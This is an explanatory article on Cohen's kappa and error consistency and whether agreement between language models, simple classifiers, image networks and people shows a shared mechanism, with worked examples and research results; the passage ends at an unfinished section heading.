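# Cohen's kappa between model outputs as a test of whether two predictors use the same mechanism

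## What is being compared when two predictors give the same answers?

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree when they sort the same items into categories, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Jacob Cohen published it in 1960, and researchers in psychology, medicine and the social sciences use it to check, for example, whether two doctors reading the same X-rays reach the same diagnoses. Machine-learning researchers also give a language model and a much simpler program the same texts to label, compute kappa between their labels, and sometimes read a high value as a sign that both programs work in the same way. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, found that three language models agreed slightly better with one simple classifier than with another, and took this as evidence about how a central operation inside the models behaves.

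A predictor is any system that assigns a label to an input, such as a language model, a classifier or a person. Its mechanism is the procedure it uses to get from the input to the label. Kappa compares labels, so a conclusion about mechanism needs a further argument.

### Three predictors and how they reach a label

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. To use one to sort news stories by topic, a researcher writes a prompt containing several stories labelled with their topics, adds a new story without a label, and takes the topic the model writes next as the new story's label. Each labelled story in the prompt is called a demonstration, and the model's use of demonstrations is called in-context learning. The word "learning" is a little misleading, because the network's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change.

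A nearest-neighbour rule (kNN) finds the k labelled examples most similar to a new input and gives that input the most common label among them.

Logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability for each label. Training fits the weights to the labelled examples, usually by gradient descent (many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the error). The resulting boundary between the classes is straight.

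Narnoli and Surdeanu gave the language model, kNN and logistic regression the same labelled examples. For each test text, they used Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, to find the k most similar texts in a training set. They put those k texts and their labels in the language model's prompt, and also used them as the neighbours for kNN and the training data for logistic regression. Because the k texts are already the nearest ones, plain kNN only has to count their labels.

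Suppose k is ten, and six of the ten stories are labelled "business" and four "technology". Plain kNN returns "business" for any new story. Logistic regression may return "technology" if the new story's embedding falls on the same side of the boundary as the four technology stories. The language model might be doing something close to either of these, or it might be recognising the topic from what it learned in training and making little use of the demonstrations.

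The comparison uses these two classifiers because of a dispute about in-context learning. Several theoretical papers propose that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, carries out something like gradient descent as it processes the demonstrations, and logistic regression represents that idea. Narnoli and Surdeanu instead compare attention, which sets how much each earlier piece of text counts, to a kNN rule that gives closer neighbours more weight.

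### Equal accuracy and agreement

People usually compare predictors by accuracy, the share of inputs each one labels correctly. But we can learn very little from accuracy about whether they give the same labels. Here are two invented predictors that sort ten film reviews into positive and negative.

| Review | Correct label | Predictor A | Predictor B | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | positive | yes |
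| 2 | negative | negative | negative | yes |
| 3 | positive | negative (wrong) | positive | no |
| 4 | negative | negative | negative | yes |
| 5 | positive | positive | negative (wrong) | no |
| 6 | negative | negative | negative | yes |
| 7 | negative | positive (wrong) | negative | no |
| 8 | positive | positive | positive | yes |
| 9 | negative | negative | positive (wrong) | no |
| 10 | positive | positive | positive | yes |

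Each predictor is right on eight of the ten reviews. A is wrong on reviews 3 and 7 and B is wrong on reviews 5 and 9, so they match on only six. Their observed agreement, the share of inputs on which two predictors match, is 0.6. If B had been wrong on reviews 3 and 7 instead, both accuracies would still be 80%, but the observed agreement would be 1.

Two predictors can agree without being accurate. If five of ten reviews are negative, two programs that label every review "positive" agree on all ten but are wrong on five. With more than two labels, two predictors can also both be wrong about an input and still disagree. For example, one might label a business story "sport" and the other might label it "politics".

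The accuracy of two predictors sets a minimum for how often they agree. Two predictors that are each right on 95 out of 100 inputs must give the same answer on at least 90 of them, however they work, because at most ten inputs can have an error from either one. High raw agreement between two good predictors is therefore unsurprising.

Two predictors can have similar accuracy even when they often give different answers. With ten demonstrations, Narnoli and Surdeanu measured an accuracy of 0.88 for kNN and 0.89 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on AG News, a collection of news stories. On AuTexTification, a dataset for detecting machine-generated text, the accuracies were 0.59 and 0.58. The two predictors differed in accuracy by only 0.01 on each dataset, but their kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.87 on AG News and 0.09 on AuTexTification.

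In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people recognise objects in the same way. Comparing accuracy could not answer this, because two systems can reach similar scores with very different strategies. So they compared individual responses, using Cohen's kappa to assess whether two systems fail on the same images.

### Mapping, algorithm and implementation

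If two predictors agree on every possible input, not just on a test set, they share an input-output mapping, which is the complete pairing of inputs with labels. They may still compute that mapping in different ways.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference between a mapping and an algorithm with two sorting methods. Quicksort picks one element, moves everything smaller to one side of it and everything larger to the other, and repeats the operation on each side. Mergesort cuts the list in half repeatedly until only single elements remain, then merges the pieces back together in order. Given the same list of numbers, both return the same sorted list, so kappa between their outputs would be perfect on any test set. In the paper's terms, the two share a "decision rule" (the mapping) but differ in "strategy" (the algorithm). Geirhos and colleagues conclude that similar output is necessary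 but not sufficient for a similar strategy.

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Computational Theory of Mind*). The top level is the task, meaning what the system computes and why. The middle level is the representation and algorithm, or how the system computes it. The bottom level is the physical machinery that runs the algorithm.

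For kNN, the mapping, the algorithm and the implementation are easy to distinguish. The mapping pairs every possible story with a topic. The algorithm measures similarities, keeps the k closest examples and counts their labels. A short script, a large database built for similarity search, and a clerk with a box of index cards could all implement that algorithm. For a language model, engineers know the implementation in detail, because they know the design of the network and the chips it runs on. But nobody wrote the algorithm down, because training produced the weights, and it takes research to work out what procedure they carry out.

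In the debate over kappa, "mechanism" means the algorithm, which is the middle level. Marr and Poggio used the word differently in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, where they described four levels and placed "mechanisms" between the algorithm and the hardware. In the narrower sense used here, a transformer and a script could share a mechanism even though they have no parts in common.

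The philosopher of psychology Jerry Fodor made much the same distinction in 1968, between two ways a computer program might match a person. A weakly equivalent program gives the same outputs for the same inputs. A strongly equivalent program also uses the same process to get from input to output, and Fodor held that only this kind explains anything about the person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of why reproducing an effect isn't enough to explain it. An atomic bomb would have been sufficient to kill President Kennedy, but that fact explains nothing about his assassination.

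A small example shows how fine the distinction can get. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes it from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One hypothesis is that for any input n it computes

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

This fits, and it correctly predicts 727 for an input of 7. A second hypothesis has the computer add (2n − n) at the end instead of n. The two formulas give identical results for every number, so they are weakly equivalent, but they are not strongly equivalent because a machine following the second does an extra doubling and subtraction. Buller, who also traces this distinction to Zenon Pylyshyn, counts two procedures as strongly equivalent if each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other and the steps between states correspond too.

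Flanagan would have accepted either formula as an explanation of the computer's behaviour, and thought it too demanding to insist on a choice between them. Buller objects that the formulas are incompatible hypotheses about what happens inside the machine, so at most one can be true. Buller seems plainly right about mechanism, but his criterion is probably too strict for the comparison with language models. The claim that in-context learning "works like" kNN is the coarser one that, somewhere in the network, the similarity between the new input and each demonstration determines how much that demonstration's label counts. Nobody expects a transformer to pass through the states of a kNN script one by one.

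The same example also shows something more important for kappa, that perfect agreement on a test set does not establish a shared mapping, let alone a shared algorithm. A program that returns whatever number it receives would match the computer on all of the first five inputs, but at 6 the program gives 6 and the computer gives 126. Because a test set is always a sample, inferring a shared mechanism from kappa takes two uncertain steps, first from agreement on the sample to a shared mapping, and then from a shared mapping to a shared algorithm. The input 6 can be called a discriminating input, one on which two candidate mechanisms give different answers. The person who assembles a test set determines whether it contains any discriminating inputs.

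If two algorithms produce the same output for every input, comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart. Buller points out that indefinitely many algorithms can perform any computable task, so ruling out candidates one by one cannot solve the problem. Miłkowski argues in *Computational Mechanisms and Models of Computation* that the evidence must instead draw on physical features of the system, such as its speed or working memory.

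Buller recounts a classic case, Sternberg's 1966 study of memory. Subjects saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and had to say whether it had been on the list. A search that stops when it finds the digit and a search that always runs to the end of the list give the same answer on every trial, but their timing differs. Reaction times grew with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position in it, which points to the search that runs to the end. Kappa between the two procedures' answers would have been 1, so it could not have distinguished them.

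Language models and simple classifiers are in some ways an easier case than sorting algorithms, because we know their mappings differ. A kappa of 0.87 means that GPT-4o-mini and kNN labelled some of the stories differently, so they cannot be computing exactly the same function. This doesn't show that their mechanisms differ, because two predictors can follow the same procedure and still give different labels. For example, kNN with five neighbours will sometimes disagree with kNN with ten.

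### Why anyone wants a test from the outside

Researchers often cannot inspect how two systems work internally, though that would be simpler than comparing their answers. Outsiders can send prompts to GPT-4o-mini and read the replies, for example, but OpenAI has not released its weights. For such models, independent researchers may only be able to compare answers.

Full access to a system does not guarantee that researchers will understand it. Geirhos and colleagues note that researchers can inspect every parameter of an image-recognition network and every pixel of its training data, and still find its behaviour hard to explain. They compare this to the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system is basically known in its entirety, though how it produces the worm's behaviour is still not fully understood. A single number based on the outputs is attractive by comparison because it is easy to calculate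 and applies equally to a network, a script and a person.

Narnoli and Surdeanu also conclude that users can safely replace a language model with kNN, which is far cheaper to run, where the demonstrations are relevant to the input. The mechanism hardly matters for this purpose, because a company that makes the swap needs the same labels, or equally good ones, on the kinds of text it will receive. That is weak equivalence over a limited range, and agreement on a fair sample of those texts is about the right evidence for it.

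Prediction is more demanding, because how a language model behaves on unusual prompts depends on which mechanism it uses. If the model does little more than count the labels of similar demonstrations, its answers will follow those labels even when they are wrong. If it mostly relies on what it learned in training, wrong labels should matter much less. Both hypotheses may fit the model's answers to ordinary, correctly labelled prompts equally well, but agreement on those prompts is the only evidence the person making the prediction has.

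The questions are whether a high kappa is good evidence that two predictors use the same mechanism, whether a low kappa is good evidence that they do not, and what else to measure when kappa is inconclusive.

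## How does Cohen's kappa correct agreement for chance?

Two people who label texts by tossing a coin will agree on about half of them. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example with less balanced labels, where 95% of the sentences in a set of conversations are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two coders who assign these labels at random, at those rates, will agree on 90.5% of the sentences (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so a measured agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Raw percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and kappa is the most widely used correction for chance agreement.

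### The formula

Cohen's formula needs two numbers, the observed agreement O and the expected agreement E, which is the share of inputs on which the two predictors would match by chance. The most they could gain over chance is 1 − E, and what they actually gained is O − E. Kappa is the actual gain as a fraction of the possible gain:

κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

Cohen described kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration" (quoted in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*).

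Cohen calculated E from each predictor's marginals, meaning how often it gives each label. Suppose a language model and a simple classifier label the same 100 film reviews.

| | Classifier: positive | Classifier: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: positive | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Model: negative | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model and the classifier both answer "positive" on 45 of the 100 reviews and both answer "negative" on 35, so their observed agreement, O, is 0.80. The model answers "positive" 60% of the time and the classifier 50%. If their answers were independent, both would answer "positive" on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the reviews and "negative" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The agreement expected by chance, E, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

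E is the agreement we would expect if the classifier's 100 answers were shuffled and reassigned to the reviews at random. There would still be 50 positives and 50 negatives, but they would no longer have any connection with the texts. Averaged over many shuffles, the model's answers would match the classifier's on 50 reviews.

With more labels, E is the sum over all of them:

E = Σ P₁(y) × P₂(y)

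Here P₁(y) is the share of inputs to which the first predictor gives label y, and P₂(y) is the same share for the second. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two coders sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information, and checks. Coder A uses the three labels 46, 44 and 10 times, coder B uses them 52, 32 and 16 times, and they agree on 88 utterances. E is 0.46 × 0.52 + 0.44 × 0.32 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.396, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396), or about 0.80.

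A kappa of 0 means that the predictors agree exactly as often as expected by chance. Kappa is negative if they agree less often than that, and it can go as low as −1 when the agreement expected by chance, E, is 0.5. If both predictors give every input the same single label, E is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined.

### What the calculation assumes

Both predictors must label the same inputs. Geirhos and colleagues note that the order doesn't matter as long as researchers can match up the answers for each input afterwards. With people, they recommend a different random order for each participant, because two tired observers who see the same order may both fail on the last images for reasons unrelated to how they recognise objects.

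Cohen assumed that each rater puts each item into exactly one category and that the categories cover every case (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999, *Beyond kappa*). A classifier always meets this condition, but a language model can answer "economy" when the permitted topics are "business", "sport", "politics" and "technology", or it can decline to answer. The researcher then has to drop the input, count the reply as an extra label or map it to the closest permitted one, and the choice can change kappa.

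Cohen's kappa also treats the labels as nominal, or unordered. If the labels are star ratings, it penalizes four stars against five as much as one star against five. Cohen published a weighted version in 1968 that gives partial credit for near misses. The weighting doesn't always make much difference. When Artstein and Poesio treat a check as halfway between a statement and a request, the value for their 100 utterances rises only from 0.801 to 0.816.

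Each input should be independent of the others. Banerjee and colleagues describe two doctors who examine both eyes of every patient. A patient's two eyes tend to be alike, so 50 patients do not provide 100 independent tests, and a researcher who counts them as 100 may report far too narrow a margin of error. Test sets of text can have the same problem, for instance if several news stories are rewrites of one agency report.

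Cohen also assumed that the raters work independently, meaning that neither sees the other's answers. Expected agreement is based on a stronger, hypothetical kind of independence, in which each predictor draws its labels at random at its own rates, so knowing one predictor's answer would tell you nothing about the other's. This assumption only sets the level of agreement at which kappa is zero, and isn't meant to describe how real predictors work.

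### Agreement on labels and agreement on errors

Researchers use the formula in two ways. Label kappa compares the labels themselves, as in the examples so far. Error consistency, the version Geirhos and colleagues used for images, first marks each answer right or wrong and then computes kappa on those marks. For two predictors with accuracies a₁ and a₂, expected agreement becomes

E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

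which is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong, if their errors are unrelated.

Now suppose the model and the classifier in the film-review example are each right on 85 of the 100 reviews. With only two labels, the two predictors agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so observed agreement is still 0.80. But E is now 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and error consistency is 0.055 / 0.255, or 0.22.

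This value and the accuracies imply that both predictors are right on 75 reviews, both are wrong on 5, and each is right on 10 that the other gets wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about two reviews. The evidence that they fail on the same inputs is therefore only about three extra shared errors.

For the same 100 pairs of answers, label kappa is 0.60 and error consistency is 0.22 because the two measures calculate chance agreement differently. Label kappa uses the agreement expected if the classifier's answers were shuffled across the reviews, which removes any link between its answers and the reviews, including its accuracy. If both predictors label a glowing review "positive" because it is positive, label kappa therefore counts the match as agreement beyond chance. Error consistency keeps each predictor's accuracy in its chance model, so its value is above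 zero only when the predictors are right or wrong on the same inputs more often than expected from their accuracies alone.

Label kappa can be high even when two predictors have nothing in common except accuracy. This can happen when each is right 85% of the time, their errors are unrelated, all labels are equally common, and wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong labels.

| Number of labels | Observed label agreement | Expected label agreement | Label kappa | Error consistency |
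|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.500 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.730 | 0.250 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.724 | 0.063 | 0.71 | 0 |

Adding labels hardly changes how often the predictors match, because nearly all their matches are correct answers. But it makes chance matches much rarer, so expected agreement falls and label kappa rises. Error consistency stays at zero because it depends only on which answers each predictor gets right.

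With three or more labels, the difference can also go the other way. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, a study of whether language models answer consistently across languages, give an example with six inputs and three labels. Both predictors are right on the first five inputs. The correct label for the sixth is 2, but one predictor answers 1 and the other answers 0. They match on five of the six labels, and label kappa is 0.71. Error consistency is a perfect 1, because they fail on exactly the same input. (Mishra and colleagues use the example to argue for a third measure, accuracy-adjusted agreement, which compares labels but bases the chance level on accuracy.)

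Which wrong answer a model gives can be useful evidence about its mechanism. When plain kNN is wrong, its answer is still the most common label among the neighbours it found. A language model that gives the same wrong label resembles kNN more closely than one that gives a different wrong label on the same input, but error consistency gives both models the same score.

### Kappa as a rate of copying

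*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more concrete way to interpret kappa. In its setup, one predictor gives each label at a fixed rate. For each input, a second predictor copies the first one's answer with probability p, and otherwise draws a label at random at the same rates. Kappa between the two then equals p.

Let P(y) be the rate at which the first predictor gives label y. The second predictor gives y at the same rate, because both its copied answers and its random answers follow P. Expected agreement is therefore S, the sum of P(y)² over all labels.

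Next comes observed agreement. Take the inputs to which the first predictor gives label y. The second predictor matches it there if it copies, which has probability p, or if it does not copy but happens to draw y anyway, which has probability (1 − p)P(y). The share of all inputs on which both give label y is therefore

P(y) × [p + (1 − p)P(y)].

Adding this up over the labels, and using the fact that the rates P(y) sum to 1, gives

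O = p + (1 − p)S.

Subtracting S leaves p − pS, which is p(1 − S). Kappa divides this by 1 − S, so

κ = p(1 − S) / (1 − S) = p.

As a check, suppose two labels are equally common and the second predictor copies the first's answer with probability p = 0.6, guessing at random otherwise. On 100 inputs, it copies 60 answers and matches by chance on half of the other 40. The predictors therefore agree on 80 inputs, compared with 50 expected by chance, so kappa is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.60, which equals p.

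The result also applies to error consistency if the two accuracies are equal, because "right" and "wrong" can be treated as labels. In the film-review example both accuracies are 85%, so we would expect an error consistency of 0.22 if one predictor copied the other's success or failure on 22% of the reviews.

"Copying" here describes a statistical pattern, so we cannot tell from the film-review table which predictor copied the other, or whether either did. Klein and colleagues extend their formula to predictors that use the labels at different rates, as these two do. Under the extended formula, the table exactly fits both a model that copies the classifier on 60% of the reviews and a classifier that copies the model on 62.5% of them.

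Two predictors can also reach a label kappa of 0.60 without copying each other. If two labels are equally common and the predictors' errors are unrelated, each predictor needs an accuracy of only about 89%. The copying model helps explain this. A two-label predictor with 85% accuracy produces the same statistics as one that copies the correct answer 70% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. Two such predictors both copy the correct answer on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of inputs, which matches the label kappa of 0.49 for two labels in the table of unrelated errors. Their agreement beyond chance comes from both matching the correct answer. In Narnoli and Surdeanu's experiments, the language model and kNN also shared a set of labelled examples, which is another possible source of matches.

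### Other models of chance

Several other coefficients use the same or nearly the same formula but calculate chance agreement differently. The simplest, S, treats all labels as equally likely. Scott's pi, from 1955, pools the two predictors' answers and assumes both assign labels at the pooled rates, whereas kappa uses each predictor's own rates. Krippendorff's alpha also uses pooled rates, with a small correction for the number of inputs. Researchers often choose alpha because it can handle missing answers, more than two raters and disagreements of different sizes.

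Gwet's AC1 differs from kappa more than Scott's pi does. For two labels, its expected agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the pooled share of one label. This is highest, at 0.5, when the labels are equally common, and falls towards zero as one label becomes more common, while expected agreement in Scott's pi rises towards one. Here is what each coefficient gives for the 100 film reviews.

| Coefficient | Model of chance | Expected agreement | Value |
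|---|---|---|---|
| S | All labels equally likely | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Scott's pi | Both draw at the pooled rates | 0.505 | 0.596 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each draws at its own rates | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled rates, small-sample correction | 0.505 | 0.598 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2π(1 − π) from the pooled rates | 0.495 | 0.604 |

The choice between kappa and AC1 makes almost no difference here because the labels are close to balanced, but it matters a lot for the conversations in which 95% of sentences are statements. If two coders both use the labels at those rates and agree on 90% of the sentences, kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89.

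Artstein and Poesio argue that researchers should choose a coefficient by what they want "chance" to mean. Scott's pi estimates how often any two coders would agree by chance, which suits a project that may later hire different coders. Cohen's kappa estimates how often the two coders who produced the data would agree by chance, so it is a sensible choice for comparing a particular language model with a particular classifier.

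In a chapter from AgreeStat, the inventor of AC1 rejects kappa's chance model. Multiplying the two predictors' rates gives a probability of agreement only if their answers are independent, and predictors that agree often are not independent. The inventor acknowledges that statisticians compare observed with expected agreement to test whether two sets of answers are related, but argues that this does not justify using the difference to measure how much the predictors agree.

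I think this is a good reason not to read 0.60 as "60% of the agreement is real".

Correcting for chance matters less when the question is which of two classifiers a language model agrees with more on the same texts, as long as the two classifiers use each label at similar rates. The agreement expected by chance is then nearly the same for both.

Kappa, pi, alpha and AC1 are all calculated without the correct answers, so replacing kappa with one of the others does not help distinguish between agreement due to a shared procedure and agreement due to both predictors being right.

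### Where "substantial" and "almost perfect" come from

Papers that report kappa often attach a word to it, such as "moderate" or "substantial". The words come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, who proposed these bands:

| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | above 0.80 |
| Substantial | above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
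| Fair | above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | from 0 up to 0.20 |
| Poor | negative |

Landis and Koch labelled ranges of kappa as benchmarks, so that they could discuss one worked example in consistent terms. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, read the records of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 69 from New Orleans and classified them as certain, probable, possible or doubtful cases of multiple sclerosis. They gave the same diagnosis for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. The counts give kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both labelled "fair". Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and did not derive the cut-offs from any data or theory.

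Banerjee and colleagues report that the bands nevertheless became standards in the literature. They give a different set, in which values below about 0.40 are poor and those above about 0.75 are excellent. The neurologists' agreement on the New Orleans patients, "fair" on the earlier scale, is thus "poor" on this one.

The bands grade how much two raters agree, whatever the reason. In the film-review example, the same model and classifier have "moderate" agreement by label kappa but "fair" agreement by error consistency. Narnoli and Surdeanu's kappas for GPT-4o-mini and kNN would count as "almost perfect" on news stories (0.87) and "slight" on detecting machine-generated text (0.09). The bands don't help to decide whether GPT-4o-mini works differently on the two tasks, or works the same way on both and differs from kNN in a respect that matters only for the second.

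Artstein and Poesio explain that if different human coders consistently produce similar results, we can infer that they understand the guidelines similarly. They add that the coders may still be wrong, since two observers can share a prejudice. The inference is reasonable because the coders are all people who have read the same instructions. A language model and a kNN script have no such common background, so inferring a shared mechanism from a high kappa between them requires some other argument.

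## Why would shared errors point to a shared strategy?

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) made the most explicit argument for inferring a shared mechanism from agreement, in their work on people and image-recognition networks. The argument relies on errors because two good predictors will match on most inputs however they work, so the few inputs they get wrong are more informative. Similarly, if two pupils each score 15 out of 20 in arithmetic and miss the same five questions, they may have learned the same faulty method, though those five may also have been the hardest.

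Geirhos and colleagues trace the idea to David Green, a hearing researcher. Green argued in 1964 that psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, should predict a person's response to each stimulus. Most researchers were averaging over many trials, and often over many people. Green called the averaged approach "molar" and the trial-by-trial approach "molecular", and predicted that accuracy would stop being a good way to compare models of perception once the models got better. This had happened in image recognition by 2020, when people and networks were both right about 96% of the time on ordinary photographs.

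### The premises

An argument from "these two fail on the same images" to "these two use the same strategy" needs three premises:

1. Predictors that use the same strategy make errors on the same inputs.
2. Predictors that use different strategies make errors on different inputs.
3. The chance model removes every other reason for two predictors to agree.

Geirhos and colleagues openly defend the idea that the same strategy leads to the same errors. This is enough for a negative conclusion, that two predictors which don't fail on the same inputs don't share a strategy, and they write that zero error consistency implies exactly this. (The premise has exceptions, since a predictor can disagree with itself on a second run.)

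Concluding from a high kappa that two predictors share a strategy requires assuming that different strategies don't often lead to the same errors. Error consistency corrects only for accuracy, so anything else that makes two predictors succeed and fail together will also raise kappa, including images that are hard for everyone. Geirhos and colleagues come close to this point when they cite the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that a correlation between two things implies some causal link, which may run through a third thing.

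"Beyond accuracy" (Geirhos et al., 2020) is inconsistent about how far its argument goes. Geirhos et al. use a sorting example to acknowledge that similar errors do not guarantee similar strategies. But when they explain the formula, they describe a kappa of zero as "independent processing strategies", a positive kappa as "similar strategies" and a negative one as "inverse strategies". They later conclude from high kappas that all the networks they tested seem to use fairly similar strategies. Their argument supports only the more cautious claim they make with the sorting example.

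### The 2020 experiments

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters and were then the standard design for image recognition. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The networks classified the same images.

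People and networks make few errors on ordinary photographs, so most of the experiments used altered images. Ten people each saw 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another (a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, for example). Ten people also saw 160 line drawings made with an edge detector and 160 black silhouettes. For comparison, two people classified ordinary ImageNet photographs.

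| Pair | Images | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Person and person | Cue conflict | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and person | Cue conflict | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and person | Cue conflict | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and person | Cue conflict | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | Cue conflict | 0.711 |
| DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 | Edges | 0.793 |

AlexNet dates from 2012, and ResNet-50 is a standard later network with 50 layers. CORnet-S has recurrent connections, which means it processes its own output again in loops, as the brain does. Its developers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. On cue-conflict images, though, it agreed with people no more than ResNet-50 did, and it agreed very well with ResNet-50. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 were each right on 18% of the images. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have been both right or both wrong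 on about 70% of the images. Their kappa of 0.711 means that they were both right or both wrong on about 91%.

The highest kappa, 0.793, was between two networks with different wiring, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. On the cue-conflict, edge and silhouette images, networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies, and that adding recurrence does not necessarily change a network's behaviour. They also found that networks with better ImageNet scores were closer to people on silhouettes, further from people on ordinary photographs, and no closer on cue-conflict images or line drawings.

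The kappa of 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people is weaker evidence of different strategies than it looks. The published accuracies for cue-conflict images count an answer as correct if it matches the object's shape, and by that standard people were right on about 78% of the images and ResNet-50 on 18%. With such a large gap, kappa could not have gone above about 0.12, even if people had also been right on every image that ResNet-50 got right. The conclusion that the strategies differ is still sound for these images, but mainly because the accuracy gap shows that people usually went by shape and the network usually did not.

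A smaller analysis in the appendix is better evidence that kappa is related to strategy. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks trained on images with altered textures, which push a network towards using shape because texture is less reliable. As the networks' preference for shape rose from 21% to 35% and then 81%, their kappa with people rose from 0.07 to 0.10 and then 0.20. The researchers knew how the strategies differed, and kappa rose as expected, though part of the rise probably came from the accuracy gap closing.

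### Later results

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), using 52 models, 17 sets of altered images and 85,120 trials from 90 people. Most models again made similar errors, even when their designs and training methods differed a lot. Averaged over all 17 sets, people still agreed with each other more than with any model. On sketches, however, a few models with very large training sets, including CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images with text, agreed with people more than with standard networks.

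The 2021 paper suggests that such different networks fail on the same images because they learned the same shortcuts, meaning cues that happen to work on the training images, such as grass behind a cow. If so, two networks of the same design trained on very different images should agree much less than two networks of different designs trained on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues found evidence for this, which suggests that kappa between networks depends heavily on what they learned to look for and less on how they are built.

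Some of the reported differences are too small to trust. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to the 2021 results, the gap between people and models remained, but no model was clearly distinct from those ranked next to it. In their simulations, the 95% interval for a single kappa was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. They recommend at least 1,000 trials, but the 2020 edge experiment had 160. The figure of 0.793 is also the highest among the 120 pairs of 16 networks, so chance has probably inflated it.

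Agreement between networks isn't always unusually high. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) applied kappa to neural data from monkeys. The average kappa was 0.23 between different networks, 0.22 between the monkeys, and 0.13 between networks and monkeys.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur in images from the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 models and 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best people in overall accuracy, but error consistency between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues inferred that the models use different strategies from people, in line with the 2020 argument that low error consistency points to different strategies.

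Some models have reached the human level of agreement on one task. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 models half of the silhouettes from the earlier experiments and compared their answers with those of the original ten people. The average kappa between two people was 0.489. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.589 against the group, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 0.49 and 0.54. The other 30 of the 34 models that were more accurate than people scored below 0.489.

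Claude Opus 4.6's kappa with humans was about as high as a typical person's, but its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 0.329 with slightly higher accuracy. If a positive kappa meant "similar strategies", Opus 4.6 would have had a strategy as human as a typical person's and Opus 4.7 would have lost it, which is hard to believe. The test had only 80 images, so some of the drop may be noise.

Athreya and Malladi do not claim that agreement implies human-like internal mechanisms, and they rewrite the formula in a way that helps to explain why it need not. Let m be 1 for each image the model gets right and 0 for each it gets wrong, and let p be the share of people who get that image right. Then

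κ = 2 Cov(m, p) / (1 − E),

where E is expected agreement and Cov(m, p) is the covariance, which is positive when the model tends to be right on the images that more people get right. Error consistency therefore measures whether the model and people find the same images difficult. A shared strategy is one possible reason for that.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, tried to take difficulty into account. They asked people and 20 vision-language models 960 questions about images. The best models reached a kappa of about 0.4 with people, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others. Some people saw the image for only 80 milliseconds, while others read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Kang and colleagues needed a stricter baseline than chance to find out which group's errors a model's errors resembled more, so they shuffled each model's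 correct answers among questions that people found about equally hard. This preserves the model's accuracy and the effect of difficulty but removes any finer match with people's errors.

For nine of the fourteen models that process the image and the question together, the real errors leaned further towards those of the people with unlimited time than the shuffled errors did. This is a more specific resemblance than a raw kappa can show, but Kang and colleagues describe the shared errors as "not evidence of shared mechanisms".

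Shared errors are some evidence for a shared mechanism if a shared mechanism would make them more likely, but that evidence may be very weak.

### How much evidence a kappa provides

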